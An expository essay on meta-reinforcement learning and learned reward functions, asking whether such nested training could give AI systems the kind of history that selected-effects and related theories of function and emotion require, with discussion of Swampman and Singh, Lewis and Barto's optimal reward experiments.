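# Meta-Learned Rewards and Update Rules, and Whether Their Training Gives AI Systems the History Some Theories of Emotion Require

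## Reinforcement learning, biological function and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. Usually a human engineer writes both the formula for the reward and the rule for updating the program in response to it. In meta-reinforcement learning, a second, slower process adjusts one or the other over many separate runs of the program. Such a system has a two-part history, a long process that shaped the learner and a shorter one in which the learner gained its own experience. Animals also have a two-part history, evolution followed by individual development, and some theories of emotion hold that a state is fear or anger only if it has roughly that sort of history. Whether an AI system's training could supply such a history depends on how the training works and on what philosophers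 of biology mean by a function.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is the program that learns, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. For example, an agent might be in a hallway with two doors. The left door gives 0.3 points as soon as it opens. The right door gives nothing but leads to a room with a chest that gives 1 point. Either way, the agent then returns to the hallway and starts again. Each pass is an *episode*, the points are the *reward*, and the agent's rule for choosing what to do is its *policy*. A policy can be random, such as choosing each door half the time.

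*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's task as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The sum over an episode is called the *return*. Later rewards are normally given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, the left door has a return of 0.3 and the right door has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Going right is better, although its first reward is lower.

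At the start the agent has no information about any of this. Many algorithms therefore build up a *value function*, which assigns to each situation, or to each action in a situation, the return that the agent can expect to follow. The agent corrects these estimates by means of a *prediction error*. For Q-learning, a widely used method, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the error as

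R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the situation that came next. The agent then moves the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which nothing comes next and the error is just the reward received minus the reward expected.

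Say that every estimate begins at zero and α is 0.5. In the first episode the agent opens the left door, receives 0.3 and raises its estimate for that door to 0.15. In the second it tries the right door. The reward is zero and the estimate for the chest is still zero, so the right door's estimate does not move. The chest then pays 1 and its own estimate rises to 0.5. When the agent goes right again in the third episode, the door still pays nothing, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, which is 0.45, and the door's estimate climbs to 0.225. That is already above the left door's 0.15, and with repetition it approaches 0.9. Credit for the chest has passed back to the door. (An agent that always took the door with the higher estimate would have gone left in the third episode and stayed there for good, which is why these algorithms mix in some random choices.)

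The chest also matters to the question of agency. Butlin argues that a program that only chooses between doors that give rewards is not an agent in any serious sense, because its choices don't affect the situations it faces next. In his view, agency begins when learning is sensitive to what an action makes possible later.

Reward is different from value. In the example, the reward is fixed from the start, while the value estimates are learned from experience. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis match reward to what psychologists call primary reward, such as the pleasantness of food, which evolution built in because it affects reproduction. They match learned values to secondary reward, the appeal that things acquire by predicting primary reward. They add that every reward signal arises inside the learner. Even when a piece of fruit triggers the signal, the animal's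 brain produces it.

A table of estimates works for two doors and a chest. Larger systems use neural networks, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, written θ. The usual way to improve them is *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly changes θ by a small step in the direction that raises the expected return most steeply. Suppose the agent has a single parameter and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If it always opens the chest, its expected return is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p). At θ = 0, the slope of the return with respect to θ is 0.15. Increasing θ by 0.15 raises the probability of going right from 50% to about 54%. A real agent does not have the formula, so it estimates the slope from the returns it gets.

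### Inner and outer loops

Everything described so far happens while one agent learns. Now suppose the building changes from time to time, so that the chest is sometimes behind the right door and sometimes behind the left. Each agent faces one building for, say, fifty episodes. Then a reset wipes its parameters, and a new agent with random parameters starts in a new building. The run from an agent's random start to its reset is a *lifetime*.

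Passing on the habit of going right would be of little use, since it is a bad habit in half the buildings. It might be worth passing on the size of a bonus, η, that each agent gets on top of the points for opening a door it has seldom tried. With η at zero, some agents settle for the 0.3 points and never find the chest. With a moderate bonus nearly all of them find it, and with a huge one they keep trying doors when they should be collecting. An engineer could run many lifetimes at each of several settings, add up the points the agents earned (leaving out the bonus), and shift η toward the setting that earned the most. After thousands of lifetimes, a new agent would know no more about where the chest is than the first one did, but it would find it much faster.

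The learning within each lifetime is the *inner loop*, and the adjustment of η across lifetimes is the *outer loop*. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* by Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, whereas meta-reinforcement learning learns all or part of the algorithm that produces the policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighboring field, cites work by Schmidhuber from 1987 for the idea of learning the algorithm.

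The numbers that the outer loop adjusts are the *meta-parameters*, η. The points that define the task are the *extrinsic reward*, and the signal the agent learns from, which may be quite different, is the *intrinsic reward*. The best η is the one that maximizes

J(η) = E[G_life]

where G_life is the extrinsic reward an agent collects over its whole lifetime and E is an average over random starting parameters and over the tasks the agents may face. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, use this objective with a neural network in place of the single bonus. Only the reward function survives from one lifetime to the next in their experiments. To improve it they compute a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to η, worked out through the agent's own learning steps.

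Engineers can also put the *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in θ, in the outer loop. The Q-learning correction above is an update rule. Researchers developed such rules by hand over years, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduces a method that finds an entire rule from data, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

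People's role in meta-learning bears on any comparison with living things. As Beck and colleagues say, meta-learning moves human effort from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding which parts of the algorithm can change. People also decide whether to reset the system. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that machines can copy the results of learning directly from one system to another, which human brains cannot do. An engineer who erases θ at the end of a lifetime therefore imposes a limit that animals have by nature.

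### Two histories, and what a heart is for

Biologists call the evolutionary history of a lineage its *phylogeny* and the development of one individual its *ontogeny*. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020), a review of learning at different timescales, illustrates how the two work together with the example of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form such cells is innate, presumably because ancestors that could quickly represent their location did better. Each animal learns which cell stands for which spot in each new environment.

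Nesting of this kind also occurs within a single life. Wang describes an early experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid a reward, with a new pair every six trials. After many pairs, the monkeys had learned to guess on the first trial and use the outcome to choose on the other five. Slow learning across pairs had produced fast learning within each pair. So nesting one learning process inside another is not enough to make the slower one a phylogeny.

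According to the *selected-effects* theory, a trait's function depends on its history. Justin Garson, one of the theory's defenders, states the traditional version roughly as follows: a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently favored it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a beating sound, but only pumping is its function. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring because of the pumping. Their hearts made the sound too, but it didn't help bring about the hearts that exist now.

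The theory is attractive because it accounts for how a function can both explain why a trait is there and set a standard that the trait can fail to meet. Zebras have stripes partly because stripes deterred biting flies in the past. A heart in cardiac arrest fails to perform its function but still has it, because the function depends on history rather than on the heart's present condition. For Garson, having a function is therefore a historical property, like being an igneous rock.

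How much history does a function require? In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed a formula, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996): the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose. The escaping gas poisons anyone who comes to mend the hose, so the leak stays. The leak fits the formula, since it is there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. Yet few people would say that the leak has the function of poisoning repairers, or that it would be malfunctioning if it failed to poison one.

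Philosophers disagree about what the hose lacks. One response ties functions to natural selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts grounded in biology in this way may avoid Boorse's counterexamples. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback can also create functions, because it too builds up complex adaptations that reliably bring about their results. Other theories leave out selection and base a part's function on how it helps sustain itself. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that these theories are too liberal.

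The hose example is also a problem for claims about AI training. Like the leak, the bonus in the two-door building stays in place because of its effects, since the outer loop would have altered it if the agents had earned fewer points. Anyone who says that the bonus therefore has a function needs to explain how it differs from the leak.

### The analogy and the argument

Machine learning researchers often compare meta-learning with evolution because in both, a slow process designs a faster learner. Griffiths observes that much machine learning solves in one step a problem that, in humans, is split between evolution and individual learning, and that meta-learning offers a way to separate the two parts again. Barto and colleagues build the comparison into their method. They score each candidate reward function by the "fitness" of agents that learn from it, and they treat the reward as something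 an agent has from birth.

These researchers are after better algorithms or a better understanding of learning, and they make no claim about emotion. But the comparison invites one. If emotions need a past made of evolution and development, and some AI systems have a past with the same structure, perhaps those systems meet the need. No published work appears to argue the point in full. Spelled out, the argument would go like this:

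1. Emotions require a history of kind H.
2. Nested optimization, an outer loop around an inner loop, is a history of kind H.
3. That optimization has produced states that do what emotions do.
4. So those states meet the history requirement for emotion.

Premise 1 goes beyond the selected-effects theory. Garson suggests that male jealousy may have the function of making males wary of cuckoldry, and holds that whether it does depends on its selection history. This claim about function leaves open whether a state with no such history could still be jealousy, whereas under premise 1 it could not. Much also depends on whether H means biological descent, selection among variants, any shaping by consequences, or an inherited system that individual learning later tunes.

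The comparison with evolution is only a reason to examine the second premise closely. Evolution and an outer loop may both be slow and both produce learners, yet differ in whatever creates functions. For example, a meta-gradient improves a single set of numbers by small calculated steps, whereas natural selection works on a population.

The argument also needs a link between the second and third premises: training must have kept the state because it did what an emotion does. Even if training were the right kind of history and a trained agent had a state that works much as fear does, the argument would fail if that state were a by-product of training, as the heart's thump is a by-product of its evolution.

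Even if all of this held, it would show only that a state of the system meets one necessary condition for being an emotion, and the state could still lack others. It also would not show that the system feels anything, since the heart has as good a selection history as any organ and nobody supposes that it feels its beating.

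## What a history requirement for emotion asks for

The first premise of the argument leaves the kind of history open. Take fear as the example, and suppose that an animal or a program is in a state that works much as fear does. Someone who thinks that its past matters could have any of four conditions in mind:

- On the *lineage version*, the state is fear only if the mechanism that produces it descends, through biological reproduction, from a fear mechanism in some ancestor.
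- On the *selection version*, it is fear only if the mechanism exists because earlier instances did what fear does and for that reason outlasted or outbred rival variants.
- On the *feedback version*, it is fear only if selection or learning preserved or strengthened the mechanism because it did what fear does.
- On the *two-stage version*, it is fear only if the individual inherited a system that already had a function and then tuned that system through its own learning.

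Any mechanism that meets the selection version also meets the feedback version, which is more permissive. Descent is different, because a mechanism can be inherited from an ancestor without doing anything useful now, like the eyes of blind cave fish.

Hardly anyone has defended a history requirement for emotion. Emotion researchers tend to assume an evolutionary past without asking what would follow if it were missing. The philosophers who have asked were mostly concerned with functions, representation or agency. To draw a conclusion about fear from a theory of function, one also needs the idea that a mental state's function makes it the kind of state it is. Philosophers call this idea teleofunctionalism, and Butlin credits versions of it to Elliott Sober and William Lycan.

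### Descent

Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, describe an emotion as a program that manages other programs. In their view, the mind consists of many specialized programs that can interfere with each other. For example, the programs for sleep need to be off when a lion is approaching. An emotion program detects a type of situation that recurred in ancestral life, then turns some programs on, turns others off and adjusts the rest. When a person alone at night fears that something is stalking them, they hear creaks and rustles more sharply, feel less hunger and pain, and try to remember where they saw a tree they could climb, while blood leaves their gut. Tooby and Cosmides define emotions by this coordinating function, which they say natural selection produced.

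Tooby and Cosmides thus make evolution part of their definition of emotion. But they are describing human beings, and they don't consider whether a machine with the same orchestration would lack the emotion. Descent isn't their main interest either. *Adaptation Versus Phylogeny*, their earlier paper (1989), distinguishes tracing continuities between species from looking for adaptations to the problems that a particular species faced. Their account of emotion belongs with the search for adaptations. What matters in it is that selection shaped the program, and in animals selection happens to work through descent. Their account therefore fits a history requirement based on selection at least as well as one based on descent.

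*Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, by the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, seems at first to draw a firmer line between organisms and machines. Nesse uses "tacit creationism" to mean treating organisms as if someone had designed them, without believing that anyone did. A machine has a blueprint and parts with specific jobs, whereas an evolved body has no single correct plan and most of its parts do several things. Nesse therefore expects emotions to overlap and to have several functions each. He compares them to blues, jazz and rock and roll, which grew out of one another and still have no clear borders. He would ask how emotions came to exist instead of what they are, and he answers that selection shaped them as special states that were advantageous in certain recurring situations.

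But he is criticizing the long search for a definitive list of basic emotions, and he does not argue that a machine could not have emotions. An engineer might still learn from him that a mechanism built to match a textbook diagram of fear may resemble the diagram more than it resembles fear.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths (not the Griffiths who wrote on human limitations) gives an argument for descent in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* It concerns what he calls *affect programs*, which are brief, automatic responses that humans share with many other vertebrates. For example, if someone pokes you hard in the back while you wait outside a nightclub, you spin round with a threatening face before you know who it was. Biologists call similar traits in different species *homologous* if they come from a common ancestor and *analogous* if selection separately fitted them to the same role. Bat wings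 and bird wings have similar aerodynamics but are built quite differently inside.

Griffiths wants scientific categories that let researchers generalize reliably from a few cases to the rest. Psychology and neuroscience study mechanisms, so for their purposes he classifies affect programs by ancestry. Fear in humans and fear in rats are homologous, meaning that they were inherited from a common ancestor, and the leading account of how the human brain processes fear rests largely on research with rats. Fear in the octopus is only analogous. It is also a response to danger, but different mechanisms can solve the same problem, so the more closely researchers examine the octopus's mechanism, the less they should expect it to resemble the rat's.

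On this view, a fear-like state in a trained program would have at best as strong a claim to be fear as the octopus's, and no amount of training would strengthen it. Only evidence of common ancestry counts. Griffiths gives the example of chimpanzee threat displays and angry human faces, which look quite different until one checks which muscles move and in what order.

Still, his conclusion is narrower than the lineage version. He says that rat fear and octopus fear make a poor category for the study of mechanisms, but he doesn't deny that octopuses feel fear, and he allows that categories based on shared function might support useful generalizations in ecology. He also thinks that "emotion" covers several kinds of thing, as "jade" covers two different minerals. The guilt of a person reflecting on a failing marriage is not an affect program, and some violent outbursts may follow a script learned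 from the person's culture. If he is right, there may be no single condition, historical or not, that all emotions must meet. Descent would matter for a handful of emotions, and for certain scientific purposes.

### Selection in a population

Garson's own theory doesn't require descent. The traditional selected-effects theory gives functions only to things that reproduce or are copied, a restriction Garson considers arbitrary. Neurons don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. A baby who discovers that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a softer one keeps using the piercing cry. Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory apply just as well to both cases. In his generalized theory, a trait's function is therefore any activity that caused the trait's *differential reproduction* or *differential retention* in a population.

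The last three words of that definition have given Garson the most trouble. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness explains which rocks are still there. But nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances, which rocks lying on a beach do not. Karen Neander, another defender of the selected-effects theory, pointed out that rocks in a pile do grind each other down. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, not only its neighbors. His critics replied with the example of rocks in a tumbler, where every rock hits every other.

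Peter Schulte proposed that the rocks do not compete. When two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one improves its own chances and, in doing so, harms the slower one's. A hard rock that grinds a soft one gains nothing and wears itself down. Garson accepts most of this, but objects that an animal fouling a pool as it drinks would count as competing with the other drinkers, since it harms them in the course of helping itself. So in the current version of the theory, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of some common resource helps or hinders the others' use of it. Cooperation counts as well as competition, so an animal that helps another reach the pool also helps make them a population.

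Garson thinks that requiring copying again would not have avoided the problem, and that the traditional theory needs a population condition too. Clay crystals may undergo a sort of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that happens to duplicate the smoother ball bearings in a batch, yet few would say that a crystal malfunctions when it fails to split.

On the selection version, a state needs more than improvement through training to count as fear. Variants of one type must have shared a resource, and one of them must have lasted because it did what fear does. A record that one variant did better than another would be weak evidence unless it also showed why. Tooby and Cosmides make a similar division among evolved traits, calling sexual jealousy an adaptation, the bodily damage caused by stress arguably a by-product of an adaptation, and inherited differences such as extreme shyness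 probably noise.

### Feedback, and an inheritance tuned by learning

The feedback version does not require rivals. Butlin takes it from Shea, who responded to cases like the leaking gas hose by listing the processes that create functions instead of trying to repair the general formula. The list consists chiefly of natural selection and learning from feedback, and Shea adds that contributing to an organism's survival can also create functions. The leak involves none of these processes, so the hose is not a counterexample to Shea's account. However, a list explains less than a single principle would, and Garson can fairly say that his theory is more unified.

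Butlin, who extends the idea to machine learning, says such a process needs an entity with features that can change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features stay. The agent in the hallway with two doors has all of these. Its value estimates are the features, opening a door is the output, and the points are the feedback. A feature that stabilizes under such a process has the function of producing whatever effect caused it to stabilize.

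This standard is easy to meet. Butlin discusses AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. In training, an algorithm compared its answers with the correct labels and adjusted its connections, so that the internal patterns associated with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda". On this account, AlexNet has parts with functions, even though Butlin denies that it is an agent. Almost any trained network would have such parts. The feedback version of the requirement is harder to meet than this suggests only because feedback must have preserved the specific effect that makes a state count as fear.

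Butlin's paper is about agency, and he mentions emotions only as one of the features of human agency that agency in general doesn't require.

The two-stage version also requires something inherited. It is modelled on a distinction that the philosopher Fred Dretske drew between two sources of representation. A *systemic* representation gets its function of indicating something from the system it belongs to, and in animals that function comes from evolution. An *acquired* representation gets its function from the individual's own learning. In an example of the acquired kind that Butlin recounts, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them good, and from then on the state makes it peck. Dretske holds that the state has now come to represent red pellets, because its connection with them is part of why learning gave it control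 over the pecking. In his terms, the bird's sensitivity to red would be systemic, and its use of red as a sign of food would be acquired.

Daniel Dennett challenged Dretske's learning requirement on the grounds that evolution or a designer could set up the same connections. Butlin replies that without the requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer, though he admits that more needs saying. He also notes that Dretske once argued that artificial intelligence could never be genuine, because intelligence has to come from learning and whatever is artificial does not. That is an odd position for someone who had written about learning in neural networks, and if that learning counts, his objection to artificial intelligence fails.

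Research on emotion also describes inherited mechanisms that experience adjusts. According to Tooby and Cosmides, a real ambush can reset a person's fear system for the rest of their life, as in post-traumatic stress. Nesse cites evidence that a lack of care early in life makes stress responses stronger, and suggests that selection may have favored a mechanism that adjusts in this way. Paul Griffiths reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz compares basic emotions to hard liquor and complex ones to cocktails, with thought as the mixer. Prinz's complex emotions also have an inherited part, though adding thought to it is not quite the same as tuning it.

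None of them says that the tuning is necessary, and Tooby and Cosmides come close to denying it. They write that children did not have to wait to be attacked in the dark before becoming careful there. If both stages were required, a child's first fear of the dark would not be fear, which is hard to believe. The two-stage version is a plausible description of most adult human emotions, but a condition on every instance would have to be weaker, perhaps requiring only that the inherited system be open to tuning.

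Theorists also disagree about how the stages connect. For Shea and Butlin, learning creates functions by itself. In an older proposal by Ruth Millikan, who helped to found the selected-effects theory, the later functions depend on the earlier ones. Something that a mechanism produces while performing its own function has a *derived* function. A connection between neurons, for example, could get its function from the evolved machinery that prunes such connections. If Millikan is right, learning passes functions on, so what it produces has a function only if the inherited mechanism had one.

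The stages can also conflict. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things like food and sex, but an addict's learning may give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Some critics see this as a flaw in any theory that lets both processes create functions. Garson finds the result interesting and notes that the traditional theory also has conflicts, because selection among groups can favor traits that selection among individuals does not.

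### What a history explains

A history requirement is attractive partly because it distinguishes an emotion that has gone wrong from one that is working as it should. When a person with a phobia panics at a harmless house spider, it is natural to say that their fear has misfired. But saying so requires knowing what the fear mechanism is for, and we can't learn that from how often it responds to harmless things.

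The evolutionary account implies that many phobias are not malfunctions. Suppose that running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy and that a leopard would do harm equal to losing 1,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 1,000. An animal that runs at just that level of risk will flee from nothing about 999 times for each real leopard, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. Tooby and Cosmides use it to explain why it can make sense to avoid a tree that is 98% likely to be free of leopards, and why many phobias look irrational today although the same bias helped our ancestors. A true malfunction might be much harder to notice. Nesse suggests that people with too little anxiety may be worse off than anxious people, but they don't go to a doctor about it.

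History may also explain what an emotion is about. Shadows and noises trigger fear more often than predators do, yet fear seems to be about danger, not shadows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, which proponents usually trace to selection. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a discussion of his work, gives the example of a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark, and so has the content "it's dark". The state can then be wrong when something other than darkness triggers it, and fear triggered by a shadow would be wrong in the same way.

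These are theories of representation in general, and it isn't clear how well they fit the simplest emotions. People feel disgust at a cockroach in their drink even when they know it is sterile. Paul Griffiths takes this to show that the process behind the disgust cannot draw on most of what the person knows. He thinks calling such a process a judgment is misleading, because it registers the situation and starts the response in a single step. A selection history might still explain why disgust is linked to contamination, but it would not follow that the disgusted person's brain contains anything like the thought that the drink is contaminated.

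A history requirement is also attractive because it offers a way to tell a state from its imitation. Butlin imagines an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and a second system that has learned, from examples of correct outputs, to do exactly what the agent does. In his view, only the first system counts as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to what its actions led to. Likewise, one might say that a chatbot that learned to write like a frightened person because its training rewarded likely text has a history of imitating fear rather than feeling it.

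Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, use an example from Donald Davidson to argue that nobody could identify emotions from brain data alone. Sunburn and a chemical burn can leave the skin in exactly the same condition, and a dermatologist might be unable to tell them apart, but only the one caused by the sun is sunburn. Adolphs and Andler think that emotions are also identified by their function, and that this generally requires knowing their "natural or engineered history". They want a science of emotion that could cover octopuses, robots and aliens, so being engineered in a laboratory would not disqualify a state.

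The example shows that some categories depend on history, but not that "fear" is one of them. An injury is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, whereas "burn" covers both injuries, and the treatment may well be the same. The two sides disagree about whether "fear" is more like "sunburn" or more like "burn."

### Swampman

Davidson also came up with the standard test case. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the swamp's matter forms an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks away and behaves just as the original would. If he then met a snake, his heart would pound, his attention would narrow and he would run. The question is whether he would be afraid.

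The lineage version permanently rules out emotion for him, because he has no ancestors. The selection and feedback versions also rule it out at first, but this may change. Some of his neurons will soon outlast others, and he will learn from the consequences of his actions, so he will start to acquire functions of his own. The two-stage version, read strictly, rules out emotion permanently, because he inherited nothing for his learning to tune. Applying the four conditions to this case shows how much the choice between them matters, even for a creature with a human brain.

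Defenders of a history requirement have mostly accepted the strange result. Butlin, citing Millikan and Shea in support, says that Swampman would not *immediately* be an agent and that this is the right verdict. He also argues against defining agency by what happens at the moment of choosing, which would avoid the result. The image classifier AlexNet and DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, do about equally little reasoning before each output. Butlin thinks they differ because DQN acts for the sake of later rewards, and that this difference lies in how each came to respond as it does.

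Garson's method suggests another defense. He offers a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O, which describes what functions are in nature, whatever people have in mind when they use the word. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had another composition would not be water, and a chemist would not give up the definition because that sounded odd. Similarly, it might be reasonable to accept one odd conclusion about an imaginary man if the theory handles hearts, stripes and phobias.

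That defense works better for functions than for fear. It is fairly easy to accept that Swampman's kidneys have, strictly speaking, no function yet, but much harder to accept that he isn't afraid as he runs from the snake. Tooby and Cosmides themselves write that a characteristic configuration of mechanisms defines the state of fear, and Swampman's mechanisms are in that configuration. So even if an account of fear starts from what evolution built, a creature with no evolutionary history can fit its description of fear.

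### Doing without a past

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that we want a concept of representation that applies to a system as it is now, without reference to its past. Under certain conditions, evolution and learning are stabilizing processes that push a system toward being one way. Cao proposes that the forces or mechanisms behind the history of selection matter, rather than the history itself. She is writing about representation, but the idea also applies to emotion. If the mechanisms that would correct and maintain Swampman's fear are already at work in him, his fear might have a function from the start.

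Those who rely on history have two replies. First, far too many effects would be stabilized under some circumstances, so nearly everything gets a function unless the theory specifies which circumstances count. Second, a present tendency cannot explain why a mechanism came to exist, which is a large part of what people use functions to explain. Whether Cao's forces avoid these problems depends on how precisely one can specify those forces.

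One can also define emotions without the demanding notion of function. Garson, following Neander, recognizes a *minimal* sense in which a thing's function is just the activity that its structure permits. In this sense the kneecap's function is to allow the knee to extend, whatever the kneecap's past. But a crushed kneecap would not be malfunctioning, because it would just have a different set of activities. Someone who defines fear by this sort of function can say that Swampman is afraid, but can no longer easily explain what it is for fear to go wrong. This seems to be the main trade-off between the two sides.

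Judgment-based accounts of emotion offer a different reason to reject the history requirement. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that anger is essentially a judgment, roughly that someone has wronged you. People who meditate or do breathing exercises can stay angry at someone who harmed them while the tension and hot feeling fade. If anger can remain without the feeling and the bodily arousal, neither is essential to it. A machine with general intelligence that could make such judgments could therefore be angry. Vaidya doesn't extend this to every emotion, and holds that rage and compassion, for instance, do require feeling.

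Vaidya mentions evolutionary history only in passing, as something that having an emotion might turn out to depend on. But Vaidya also describes a "generation-individuation fallacy", which is to infer that a bodily process is essential to anger because it causes anger in humans. What brings a state about need not be part of what makes it the state it is. Likewise, the fact that natural selection produced human anger does not show that anger must come from natural selection.

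This is a correct criticism of careless arguments, and it rules out inferring the requirement directly from the facts of human evolution. It doesn't show that the requirement is false, because the cause of some things, such as sunburn or igneous rock, is part of what they are. History may also be necessary for the judgment involved in anger. Judging that someone has wronged you means being in a state with a certain content, and on a teleological theory a state gets its content from its functions, and so from its past. A defender of the history requirement could therefore accept everything Vaidya says about anger and still deny that Swampman is angry, by arguing that he cannot yet judge anything.

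Vaidya's reply to a different objection suggests a partial answer. Some philosophers hold that a machine's words have only the meaning its programmers gave them. Vaidya replies that borrowed meaning is still meaning. A student who uses a historical figure's name to mean whomever the teacher meant is still talking about that person. Perhaps a machine could likewise borrow what it needs for its judgments from the people whose language it uses. This answer would work better for a chatbot than for Swampman, who learned nothing from anyone.

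So the case for a history requirement is respectable but not compelling. It is at its best where an emotion can malfunction or be mistaken, and at its weakest where a creature does everything that a frightened animal does and lacks only the past. Someone who does accept a requirement would have to ask different things of a trained system depending on the version:

| Version | Could Swampman ever qualify? | Questions about a trained system |
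|---|---|---|
| Lineage | No, because he has no ancestors | Does the mechanism descend by reproduction from an emotion mechanism in an animal? |
| Selection | Yes, once his neurons or habits have competed | Were there rival variants of the same type? Did one variant's use of a common resource affect the others' use of it? Did the survivor last because it did what the emotion does? |
| Feedback | Yes, once he has learned from consequences | Did the system's outputs bring feedback that determined which of its features stayed? Did the feature stay because of the effect typical of the emotion, or is that effect a by-product? |
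| Two-stage | Not on a strict reading, because he inherited nothing | Did the system begin its lifetime with something that already had a function? Did its own learning then tune that thing? |

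## How a reward function is learned across many lifetimes

Applying the questions in that table to a real system requires knowing what its outer loop adjusted and what standard it used to evaluate the results. In the simplest cases, the outer loop adjusts only a reward function.

### The optimal reward problem

An animal that received a reward signal only when it produced offspring would have very little to learn from, and would probably starve before the first reward arrived. Real animals find food rewarding, and often play and exploration too, although these affect reproduction only indirectly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to work out which indirect things a given learner ought to find rewarding. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its general form:

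r* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here A is a learning agent and R is the set of reward functions it could use. For a given r in R, the agent spends a lifetime learning from r in an environment e drawn from the distribution P. The history h is the complete record of that lifetime, and the *fitness* F(h) is a single number that scores it. The best reward function, r*, has the highest average fitness over many environments and lifetimes. Maximizing J(η) is the same problem, with the extrinsic return of a lifetime as the fitness.

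The agent learns only from r, and F is used only to compare reward functions. One reward function in R copies fitness, for example by giving a point each time the agent does something that raises its score. Since the search includes this *fitness-based* reward, the best reward function can't do worse than the copy. It can do better because agents have short lifetimes, incomplete information and imperfect learning rules. Singh and colleagues note that rewarding fitness alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, full information and a perfect learning rule.

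They call this perspective evolutionary, but they describe the search as "unconstrained by a commitment to any specific evolutionary process". The formula defines a good reward function and leaves open how anyone finds it. Breeding a population would be one way and following a gradient would be another. In most of their own experiments they simply wrote down a long list of candidates and tried them all. (*The pursuit of happiness*, which uses the framework to study habituation and comparison, speaks of objective and subjective reward and also has the designer search a grid.)

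### Boxes, water and worms

The best-known experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain boxes, and their locations change between lifetimes but not within one. A closed box can contain food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step, before the food escapes. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The agent's fitness is the number of times it eats.

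Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that depended on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box, but not on where the agent was. They tried 54,000 of these, scoring each by the average number of meals that Q-learning agents ate in 200 sampled environments. In one version, closed boxes held food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In a harsher version, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first 10,000. No agent could gain fitness during those steps, so an agent with a fitness-based reward got the same signal whatever it did.

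In the harsher version, the best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, depending on whether one or both boxes were open. A hungry agent got −0.05 at nearly every step but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so opening a box was rewarding only by comparison. When food was available from the start, the best reward function gave a positive reward, 0.1 or 0.2, for a half-open box. In both versions, agents learned to open boxes for the sake of opening them. Those that had spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes already knew how to open them when the food appeared, and they ate at an almost steady rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

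An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that, so the most productive routine is to run back and forth between them. Agents with the best reward ended up doing this, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. Some of the 54,000 candidate rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

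In their earlier paper, Singh and colleagues describe this as two kinds of adaptation. Agents get food by opening boxes in every one of these environments, so the reward function can preserve that information across lifetimes. The locations of the boxes differ between environments, so each agent has to learn them.

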